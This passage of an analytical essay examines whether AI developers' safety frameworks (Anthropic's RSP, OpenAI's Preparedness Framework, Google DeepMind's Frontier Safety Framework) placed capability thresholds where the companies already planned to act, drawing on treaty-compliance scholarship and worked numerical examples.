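# Whether AI Developers Placed Capability Thresholds Where They Already Planned to Act

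## How capability thresholds are supposed to trigger safeguards

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds the most advanced AI models states which dangerous capabilities it will test them for, and what protections it will have in place if it finds one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar documents, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Nine give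 conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development.

Critics suspect that developers placed these thresholds where they already planned to act. If so, a company's model reaches a threshold at about the time the required safeguards are ready. The company was about to finish those safeguards anyway, so the framework has very little effect on what it does.

### If-then commitments

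Frameworks are built from if-then commitments. In each one, a developer pledges that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y will be in place, and that the developer will delay if it is not. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, works through one example at length. Its author had helped develop the idea in 2023.

The developer first names a dangerous capability, such as a chatbot's ability to stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. In this case, the threshold is the point at which a malicious person would have a substantial chance, with the model's guidance, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

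The developer then has to test whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment would recruit capable people with no relevant training, give some of them the model, and count how many produced a weapon, but developers can't run it. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive, so they mostly ask the model questions about biology and chemistry that are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails would presumably be a poor adviser, but one that passes may not be a good one, so these tests can support a finding that a model is safe much better than a finding that it is dangerous. Testers also have to work hard to draw out a model's best performance, because better prompts, further training or extra tools can reveal abilities that a first attempt missed.

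Next, the developer compares the results with the threshold. Because a result below the threshold is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, the Carnegie Endowment primer describes leaving a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is fairly near instead of waiting until it is clearly present.

The next part is the required safeguards, the protections that the framework attaches to the threshold. In the example, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting weapons advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. Secure storage matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse to give such advice.

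If the safeguards are not ready, the developer has to wait. In the strict form of the example, it is not allowed to release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. The earlier steps take staff and engineering time, but waiting can mean losing a product launch, so this is the step where a commitment is most likely to hurt the developer.

### Three designs and their current versions

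Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for labs handling dangerous organisms. ASL-3 protections were stricter than ASL-2 protections and meant for more capable models. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it had trouble specifying protections for models several generations away. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

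Much of that changed with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, which also dropped the pledge to pause regardless of what competitors were doing. Anthropic now separates the measures it will pursue on its own from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which match safeguards to capabilities. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as nonbinding and grades itself against. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on its models and the gaps in their protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, keeps this layout, with the industry recommendations first and the ASLs moved to an appendix of notes.

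OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the top two levels and applies them to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. "Severe" here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what would meet that standard.

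OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Staff compile automated test results into a report for the group. The tests have "indicative" pass marks, but no score triggers safeguards by itself. The group considers all the evidence together and can ask for deeper study first. It then reviews a second report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

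Version 2 still appears to be in force, though OpenAI has since added safety procedures outside it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to revise the framework and said the company needed a broader approach. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first Critical designation, for the cybersecurity capabilities of a model called Astra. By November, OpenAI required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a second model was rated Critical that month, so the framework's two levels were still in use.

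Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. The distinctive feature of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is a set of earlier "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert obliges the company to assess how close the model is to that level and to draw up a response plan. The plan usually centres on new safeguards, but if the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold.

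The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, did not specify which safeguards went with which capability level, as the Carnegie Endowment primer noted at the time. The company now recommends a security level for model weights at each capability level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For protections against misuse, it prescribes a process in which the company develops and tests safeguards, then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept that argument before an external release. The company may wait until a model reaches a capability level to choose the specific measures. It may also accept weaker security if comparable models elsewhere have weaker security too. Version 3.1 added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. *Strengthening our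 Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) presents them as a way to catch less extreme risks sooner.

All three developers have had a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, and the wording is close enough to compare.

| Framework | Threshold, in short | Safeguards attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic version 2.2, from the text in METR | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and using, such weapons | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft of weights |
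| OpenAI version 2, High | Meaningful help to novices, compared with tools available in 2021, in creating known threats | High-standard misuse safeguards before external release, and High-standard security |
| Google DeepMind version 3.1, uplift level 1 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Safety case before external release, and recommended security level 2+ |

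Each developer's own staff interpret words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "severe", so where a threshold sits relative to the developer's plans depends on more than the capability it names. It depends just as much on the required safeguard, because a demanding capability level paired with an easy safeguard requires little of the developer. The developer makes some of the choices that determine a threshold's placement publicly, when it publishes the framework, and others internally, when a finished model is awaiting release.

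### What the frameworks were meant to achieve

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 it set out four effects that it had hoped for in 2023, and gave its own verdict on each.

The first was an internal forcing function, a public goal that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise neglect or postpone. If a large and growing company makes certain safeguards a condition of launching a model, its teams should build them faster. Anthropic considers this a success. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, automated filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own work. Its statement that it built the filters to comply is relevant evidence, but doesn't show what it would have built without the policy.

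Anthropic also hoped for a race to the top, in which rivals would copy the policy and lawmakers would later borrow from it. It claims success here too: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, some companies added comparable filters for bioweapons content, and California, New York and the EU now expect large developers to publish such frameworks.

Anthropic's third hope was that thresholds would build more consensus about risk. A model reaching a threshold would be a public event, and Anthropic would take the evidence to other companies and governments. This mostly failed. Anthropic found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results remain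 ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

Finally, Anthropic expected that some later safeguards, such as protecting a model against misuse by states, would be beyond any single company. It hoped that by the time these were needed, governments would see the danger and help. Anthropic says governments have moved slowly and the political mood has shifted towards competitiveness. It cites RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

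Only the forcing function requires a threshold to change the behavior of the company that set it. The race to the top could work even if Anthropic would have built all its safeguards without a policy, because a published commitment may still put pressure on competitors or give legislators a template. A finding that thresholds did little inside the companies that set them would be serious, but it would not make the frameworks worthless.

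### The two claims

One of the critics' two claims is that thresholds coincided with plans the developers already had. A developer could arrange this when it first chose the capability level and the safeguard, when it judged whether a particular model had crossed the threshold, or when it rewrote the policy as a model came close. Anthropic acknowledged this kind of option in 2026, writing that it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to make compliance easy but had chosen not to because this "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP".

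The other claim is that the coincidence shows the framework had little counterfactual effect, meaning the developer would have done much the same without it. This claim needs separate support, because a framework that works well produces the same coincidence. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. Flynn and colleagues write that Google DeepMind normally applies protections before a model reaches a critical level. The Carnegie Endowment primer lists such planning among the main benefits of if-then commitments, because a company that expects a capability within a certain number of years can staff its security and misuse teams in time. It quotes Anthropic saying that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time.

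A company that follows this advice will have nearly finished its safeguards by the time the model is ready. To an outsider who looks only at the launch, the threshold will seem to have required no extra work, just as it would if the safeguards had been in the company's product plan all along. To distinguish these cases, the outsider needs to know when the company began planning the safeguards and why.

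Whether developers set thresholds where they already planned to act matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on voluntary frameworks, which now includes legislators. In the passages that METR reproduces, California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers the thresholds it uses. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company could meet that condition with a tier whose safeguards it is about to ship, because the condition depends on what the model can do today and not on the developer's plans. If thresholds mostly record what companies were going to do anyway, rules like these produce useful disclosure but give little protection when safety conflicts with the release schedule. Holding companies to their frameworks, and tracking how they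 edit them, is much more valuable if thresholds do change what companies do.

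## When a threshold changes what a developer does

To find out whether a threshold had any effect, an observer has to compare what the developer did with what it would have done without publishing a framework. A threshold is binding if it changes what the developer does, and slack if the developer would have met the requirement anyway. Economists use the same words for spending limits. A $100 limit is slack for a shopper who wants to spend only $60.

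A threshold is binding if it changes what the developer does. This is separate from compliance (whether the developer kept its rule) and adequacy (whether the safeguard was good enough for the danger). Suppose a company was always going to launch its chatbot with an excellent filter against questions about weapons, and its framework happens to require one. The company complies and the filter is adequate, but the threshold changed nothing. If another company had planned no filter and built a poor one only because its framework required a filter, the threshold was binding even though the safeguard was inadequate. A threshold can also be binding when a company breaks its own rule, for example if the company finishes most of the required security work when it would otherwise have done none. So an audit showing that a developer followed its framework, or a test showing that its filters work, doesn't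 tell us what the framework changed.

A threshold can also change a safeguard that the developer would have adopted anyway. Suppose a developer plans to add a filter to its consumer app in September, on a setting that stops most casual attempts. Because of its framework, it launches the filter in May, on a stricter setting, and also applies it to business customers who reach the model through their own software. The threshold was slack on whether there would be a filter, but binding on the filter's timing, strength and coverage. A critic who finds the filter in the company's old product plan has shown only that the company planned to add one.

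### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show why outsiders find this hard to judge. A safeguard is worth a total of 6 to a developer through fewer scandals, easier sales to cautious customers, and the value its leaders place on preventing harm. If the developer broke its pledge to build the safeguard, it would lose 3 through bad press, unhappy staff and lost trust. Whether it builds the safeguard then depends on how much the safeguard costs.

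| Cost of the safeguard | Net result of building it | Net result of breaking the pledge | Without a pledge | With a pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2 | −3 | Builds it | Builds it |
| 8 | −2 | −3 | Doesn't build it | Builds it |
| 12 | −6 | −3 | Doesn't build it | Rewrites the pledge |

At a cost of 4, the developer comes out ahead by building the safeguard, so the threshold is slack. At 8, it would rather not build, but it does because building loses 2 and breaking the pledge loses 3. The threshold is binding, since the safeguard exists only because of the pledge. At 12, the developer would lose more by keeping the pledge than by breaking it, so it rewrites the pledge. The threshold is then neither slack nor binding on the safeguard, because the developer doesn't build it with or without the pledge.

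An outsider sees the same thing whether the safeguard costs 4 or 8. A model approaches the threshold, and the developer adds the safeguard and announces that it has kept its word. Knowing the cost would not show whether the threshold changed the developer's decision, because a developer that values the safeguard at 10 would find it worth adopting even at a cost of 8. The outsider would also need to know how much the developer values the safeguard, which is harder to find out and which the developer has reasons to overstate or understate.

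The pledge changes what the developer does only when the safeguard costs between 6 and 9. The width of that range, 3, equals the cost of breaking the pledge. If breaking it cost 7, the developer would build the safeguard even at a cost of 12.

For real developers, much of this penalty is other people's anger. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes public anger as the enforcement mechanism behind Anthropic's original policy. Revising a policy also takes work inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer and later joined Anthropic, began pushing for what became version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before it took effect. His personal post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), also describes a case close to the bottom row of the table, in which a company with little interest in reducing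 risk makes a commitment to look good. He expects the commitment to have almost no effect, and the company to abandon it once it would clearly restrict what the company does.

Early preparation can also lower the cost of finishing a safeguard by launch. If the pledge leads the developer to hire a team early, a safeguard that would have cost 8 may cost only 4 more by launch day, and the developer would then finish it even without the pledge. The right comparison is therefore with a developer that never had a framework, because one that drops its framework at the last minute has already made these preparations.

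For the same reason, it is hard to learn much from what happens after a developer withdraws a pledge. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections when it dropped its commitment to pause. This suggests the protections were worth keeping once Anthropic had them, but we can't tell from it whether Anthropic would have built them without the earlier policy.

### The argument and its premises

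With these definitions, the critics' case against the frameworks goes as follows.

1. A framework has an effect only to the extent that the developer departs from what it would have done without it.
2. Developers had already planned the safeguards that their thresholds required, and would have delivered them anyway.
3. No threshold has forced a developer into an unwanted action, meaning a delay, restriction or expense that it would have avoided had the framework not required it.
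4. Therefore, nobody has shown that the frameworks had much effect on the developers that wrote them.

Premise 1 is a definition, and a fair one if the subject is what happens inside the company. It leaves out other benefits, such as giving legislators a model to copy. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims, and the argument depends on them.

Premise 2 makes one claim about what a developer planned and another about what it would have done without the threshold. Dated documents could show that the developer planned a safeguard before it wrote the threshold, but they can't as easily show that it would have carried out the plan. Companies often postpone or cancel planned work, especially work that brings in no revenue, and a forcing function is supposed to prevent this. A plan may also exist because staff knew a framework was coming. To support premise 2, a critic therefore needs evidence that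 the developer had reasons for the plan other than the framework, and that it would likely have finished the work on the same schedule without the threshold.

Premise 3 looks easier to check, because a cancelled launch is hard to hide. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would eventually force it to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, opened a prediction market on whether this would happen, and Mowshowitz reports that its probability was about 0% by April 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn the pause commitment by then, which partly explains the low probability. The result still fits the critics' view that the commitment never forced a pause.

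But an unwanted action can be something other than a pause, such as spending money on filters or moving engineers from a product to security, and outsiders rarely see either. Karnofsky complains that Anthropic's old policy distorted the company's work on safeguards and risk assessment "on a daily basis" and says he did not want this to continue. A policy that only described what everyone was going to do anyway would not have distorted that work. His complaint is therefore some evidence against premise 3, even though he made it to argue for changing the policy. It also shows that a framework's effect can be harmful, since it may push a company into work that reduces risk less than the work it displaces.

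An action may also be "unwanted" by only part of a company. For example, the safety team may want a strict filter while the sales team wants none. If the company adopts the strict filter but would not have done so without the framework, the framework changed what the company did, even though the safety team wanted the filter all along.

If critics could prove both factual premises, they could conclude that the frameworks had little effect, which is a stronger claim than the one in step 4. If defenders have merely failed to disprove the premises, only the claim in step 4 follows. That claim still gives legislators a reason to be wary, but it doesn't show that the frameworks failed.

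### The same dispute about treaties

Political scientists have had this argument about treaties since the 1990s. Scholars in the managerial school found that countries mostly keep the treaties they sign, with little enforcement. They concluded that enforcement doesn't matter much, and that countries that fall short usually need clearer rules or practical help.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that countries mostly comply with their treaties, but not that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She finds few mistakes at their concerts and few in a district that made no cuts, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras with less time to rehearse may have switched to easier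 music. Countries also choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. Countries will comply very well with a shallow treaty, but it will have almost no effect. One of their examples is the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, which froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was building none at the time, and the agreement let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. They also note that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required the cuts. The critics of AI frameworks make the same claim when they say that developers placed thresholds where they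 already planned to act.

In their account, deeper agreements also need stronger punishments. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. Each would gain from cheating, so the agreement survives only if each would lose more from the other's retaliation than it would gain by cheating. A 5% cut needs a threat of two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever can support a cut of only about 37%. The worked example above has the same structure, with the penalty for breaking the pledge in place of retaliation. If bad press and unhappy staff are the only penalty, developers should be able to keep pledges that require small sacrifices but not very large ones.

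Measuring depth requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when countries signed or the trend before then, and admit that both are crude. For AI, the situation in 2023 is a poor baseline because developers would have improved their safeguards somewhat over the next three years anyway. The earlier trend is not much better, because there was hardly any history of such safeguards to extrapolate from. Both baselines also fail when the actors change. Some later arms treaties look deep compared with Cold War behaviour, but the Soviet system that produced that behaviour was disappearing. The leading AI companies have also changed a great deal since 2023, in their size, customers and competition.

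A later exchange measured the problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it agree not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) studied up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in about 26% of the years observed, compared with about 76% for countries that had not. Taken at face value, this difference would suggest that accepting Article VIII had a very large effect.

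But the share of signatories with restrictions had begun to fall sharply about four years before they signed, from 70% to 31%. The IMF encouraged members to remove their restrictions first and then urged them to sign, so the signatories were largely countries that already complied. Von Stein calls this screening, in which a treaty sorts willing countries from unwilling ones, as opposed to constraining, in which it changes what they do. She used a statistical model to account for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

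Simmons, whose earlier study von Stein had reanalysed, replied with Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argue that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Only a government that expects to comply will sign. Later, an unforeseen crisis may tempt it to bring the restrictions back. Because it has staked its reputation on the promise, it will try harder to avoid doing so than a similar government that never signed.

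They also deny that early compliance counts against a treaty. A government that would be embarrassed to sign and then fail has good reason to make sure it can comply before it signs. If the prospect of signing caused these early changes, they are part of the treaty's effect, and a study that counts only changes made after signing will underestimate that effect. An AI developer that hires a security team two years before its model reaches a threshold is in much the same position.

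Simmons and Hopkins also dispute the statistics. The earlier study estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, and von Stein's model reduced this to 13. Simmons and Hopkins attribute most of the difference to choices in her model other than the correction for screening, such as how it handles time. When they held those choices fixed, the correction lowered the estimate only from 13.7 points to 9.8 for the first year after a country's last restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 for the second. They then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and found effects close to the original estimate.

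Their theoretical point, that evidence of screening does not rule out constraint, seems entirely right to me, but their statistics are less decisive. Matching countries on traits that researchers can measure does not remove differences in traits they can't, which was von Stein's main worry. Early compliance may be an effect of the treaty, but somebody still has to show that it is. These researchers had 3,100 yearly observations of countries and still disagreed by a factor of two. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and nearly all of them have frameworks, so statistical comparison is unlikely to settle the matter. We will have to rely mostly on evidence about how particular decisions came about.

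### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Failing to find an effect is good evidence that there is none only if the search would probably have found one. Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model and which safeguards it announces, but they mostly can't see the hiring requests, draft schedules and arguments between teams that a threshold would influence. A threshold could therefore change a lot without leaving much public evidence.

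A commitment that works as a deterrent is the hardest kind to assess. If a city sets such a high fine for parking in front of a fire station that nobody does it, the city collects no fines there, just as it collects none on an empty street where nobody wants to park. A commitment to pause could work the same way. If an AI company's staff believe that a launch will stop unless the security work is finished, they may finish it early, and then there is no pause. The public would also see no pause if the commitment had no effect.

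Countries may rarely face sanctions under a treaty because they did not want to cheat, because the treaty required little of them, or because the threat of sanctions kept them in line. Without knowing the reason, we can learn little from how rarely sanctions are used. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes scholars who cite this rarity as one reason to call formal enforcement provisions almost irrelevant.

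During the debate over version 3.0, one participant compared Anthropic's pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a nuclear attack may do nothing but harm, yet a country promises to retaliate so that nobody attacks. By analogy, a pause might be a bad idea once developers are racing, but a firm enough promise to pause might have helped prevent the race. A company that will pause only if pausing seems wise at the time has given up that benefit.

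Defenders of the frameworks can't rely on this possibility alone, because anyone can claim that deterrence worked when nothing happened. They need evidence that people believed the threat and acted on it, and there is some evidence that people believed it. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. A threat can change behaviour while people believe it, even if the company would not have carried it out.

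There is also evidence that the threat had weakened. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls that by January 2025 many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that May, some of them could therefore have known that the commitment to pause might not last.

### What trouble-free activations prove

An activation is a developer's decision to apply a threshold's safeguards to a particular model. If several activations go smoothly, with no delay or visible sacrifice, that may be evidence that the thresholds didn't change what the developer did. The evidence is weaker the more often thresholds that do change a developer's actions would also lead to smooth activations.

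Suppose an activation has a 95% chance of going smoothly if the thresholds are slack, with the remaining 5% covering ordinary problems such as a late software fix. If the thresholds are binding, suppose the chance is only 40%, because binding thresholds usually cause visible trouble. Each smooth activation then multiplies the odds that the thresholds are slack by 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, and three independent ones multiply the odds by about 13. After those three, someone who began with even odds would be 93% confident that the thresholds were slack.

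If binding thresholds make developers prepare early, as the frameworks are designed to do, an activation under a binding threshold might go smoothly with probability 0.90. Each smooth activation then multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, and three multiply them by about 1.2. The same person would move only from 50% to 54%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how both sides can agree about how the launches went and still draw very different conclusions, because they disagree about how much early preparation a binding threshold would produce. Evidence about when the preparation began and who asked for it might resolve that disagreement, but more smooth launches won't.

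Even the larger factor of 13 assumes the three activations are independent, which real ones often aren't. A developer that has built a filter for one model can reuse most of it for the next, so the second activation is likely to go smoothly whether or not the threshold is binding. If all three activations depend on the same earlier work, together they may provide little more evidence than one would. With the first set of numbers, a single activation raises someone's credence from 50% to about 70%.

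Visible trouble would be much more informative than a smooth activation. On the first set of numbers, an activation runs into trouble with probability 0.60 if thresholds are binding and 0.05 if they are slack. One troubled activation would therefore multiply the odds of a binding threshold by 12, nearly cancelling the evidence from three smooth ones. With early preparation, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, so the factor is only 2. In either case, the trouble has to come from the threshold rather than, say, a bug or a government request.

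### "They'd have wanted to anyway"

The most direct statement of the critics' view in the 2026 debate came from a commenter on Karnofsky's post who was broadly sympathetic to Anthropic. The commenter doubted that AI companies would pause on their own solely because of a policy like Anthropic's original one. If they do pause, the commenter wrote, "it's because they'd have wanted to anyway", since whatever led them to adopt the policy would also lead them to pause.

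The commenter, who was not Karnofsky, said they had no decision-making power at Anthropic and did not speak for it, so the remark is one person's judgement and not an admission by the company. Others closer to the policy have said similar things under their own names. Thomas says he has thought for some time that a pause by one company alone was relatively unlikely. Karnofsky writes that companies are not planning to take the most ambitious safety measures on their own, whatever is in their policies.

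The comment is von Stein's screening argument applied to AI companies. A concern about risk leads a company both to write a framework and, later, to hold back a dangerous model. Outsiders can learn something about the company from the framework, but the framework doesn't cause the restraint. If this is right, even a real pause would not prove that a threshold was binding, because the company might have paused without a framework. The commenter did think that Anthropic might someday stop or slow down sharply because it judged this wise.

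However, this argument holds only if a company's reasons for writing a policy last until the policy becomes hard to follow. People often make commitments because they expect their motives to weaken. A company may write its framework while it is small and cautious, but have large investors, impatient customers and a rival about to launch by the time it reaches the threshold. Simmons and Hopkins make the same point about governments that sign a treaty sincerely and later face a crisis. A promise could then hold a company to a decision it would no longer make, if breaking the promise would do the company enough harm.

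The comment also covers only pauses, which are probably the most expensive thing a framework can require. In the worked example, a pause would be a safeguard that costs 12 or more. A penalty of 3 is too small to make a developer pause, but it could still make one build a filter that costs 8. Karnofsky expects little from promises to pause, but he credits Anthropic's policy with "some impressive impacts".

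## How the thresholds were chosen and which safeguards were then under way

A developer setting a capability threshold can start from the harm it wants to prevent, the safeguards it believes it can build, or what its current models can do. Because all three can lead to much the same wording in a published policy, outsiders have to look for other evidence of how the threshold was chosen, such as analysis written beforehand, test scores from the time, and the dates on which safeguard work began.

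### Where a threshold can come from

A threat model describes who might cause a disaster, how they would do it, and what currently stops them. For biological weapons, a developer would work out which steps most people fail at and how much help from a chatbot it would take for many more to succeed. The developer should set the threshold where that help makes serious harm likely, and require a safeguard strong enough to prevent the harm, whether or not it knows how to build one. A developer that placed a threshold this way should have a written analysis that predates the threshold, and it probably couldn't meet some of the requirements when it wrote them.

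In placement by feasibility, the developer starts with what its security and engineering staff estimate they can finish, by when and at what cost, and then requires about that much. Internal schedules and hiring requests would be the best evidence of this. Outsiders can look for requirements that never exceed what the company can deliver, and for rules that become vague at about the point where its engineering plans end.

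Evidence that a company could build a safeguard does not show that it planned to, and committing to the safeguard may be what leads the company to build it. Karnofsky now thinks the best forcing functions set ambitious but achievable targets, which means deliberately placing thresholds according to what is feasible. A threshold is slack only if the company tied it to safeguards it was going to deliver anyway.

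A developer sets a threshold by present performance when it bases the threshold on what its current models score, so that they pass. The threshold may be a capability level slightly above the newest model's, or an acceptance criterion (a test result required for release) that the model already on sale meets. To recognise this, an outsider needs the threshold and the models' scores on the same test, both from the date the developer set the threshold. A narrow gap proves little by itself. A company that set the threshold below its best model might have to withdraw a product the day it published the policy, so most frameworks will start with existing models on the permitted side. It would be stronger evidence if the developer moved the threshold whenever a new model came close.

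A developer might also combine these methods, taking the capability level from a threat model and the safeguard from its engineering schedule. The choice to base thresholds on capabilities was itself partly practical. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares capability thresholds with limits on computing power and limits on risk itself. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no such records for their systems. The Forum calls capability thresholds a compromise, because they are more closely tied to harm than computing power is and easier to measure than risk. It also wants developers to set thresholds early, because protections against biological and cyber threats may take a long time to build.

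The published frameworks reveal little about how developers chose their thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve of them against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They found that no developer documented how it decided how much risk to accept, or justified in advance why a given safeguard would keep the risk acceptable at a given threshold. They point out that a company that never states an acceptable level of risk sets one implicitly through the safeguards it picks. They graded only what the companies had committed to on paper, and a company may have better analysis that it hasn't published. Without that analysis, the best public evidence is the order in which thresholds and safeguards appeared.

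### Anthropic's first version

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Under it, a model needed ASL-3 protection if access to the model could substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if the model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

This is the language of threat modelling, but Anthropic had not finished its threat models and used the word "substantially" in place of the missing analysis. It planned to settle, in order, who might attack and how, which capabilities would make such an attack much more likely, and which tests would detect those capabilities. It was starting with biology, and it warned of fundamental disagreements at every stage.

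The test for self-copying was more exact but just as provisional. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to open-source software. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold by passing half the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and wrote that they would almost certainly change substantially.

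Anthropic classified Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2, and earlier tests had placed a similar model below ASL-3. But it saw a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3. It described the ASL-3 security and testing requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. It began applying them 20 months later, within that range.

One level down, ASL-2 is a much clearer case of a level set to match what a developer was already doing. Anthropic described ASL-2 as its current safety level, and it had already promised many of the ASL-2 measures, some of them at the White House that July. It told readers that the policy would not change its existing products beyond safety practices it already followed. Apart from the duty to keep testing for signs of ASL-3, ASL-2 was close to a written record of what the company was doing. Anthropic was open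 about this, and a scale of safety levels has to start somewhere, but a test of whether the policy changed anything has to look at ASL-3 and above.

Some ASL-3 work was also under way. In its summary of the levels, Anthropic wrote that it was "currently preparing these measures" for ASL-3. It had begun the security programme and started classifying its confidential data, but had not yet fully divided up access to its code. It already ran a classifier on its app and API to detect harmful requests and answers.

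Anthropic did not have a filter that could withstand attacks by experts. Under the ASL-3 rules, world-class specialists would attack a model's protections for at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject. Anthropic could release the model only if they failed to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. The company warned that meeting its higher levels might take research breakthroughs. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. That promise was easy to write, but Anthropic would have had less reason to make it if it had been sure its safeguards would be ready on time.

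Critics can fairly say that the ASL-3 security requirements described a programme Anthropic had already started, but their case is weaker on misuse. The misuse requirement went well beyond the classifier Anthropic was running, and in 2023 the company could not have known whether a filter that strong would work at a price it was willing to pay.

### From the plan to the activation

The next public sign of work on misuse came in August 2024, eleven months after the threshold. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's protections on a wide range of subjects. The company wanted people to attack safeguards it was still developing, which it called its next generation.

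On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy together with a description of the ASL-3 safeguards it planned. Its teams were already developing and building the protections against misuse, which would have four layers:

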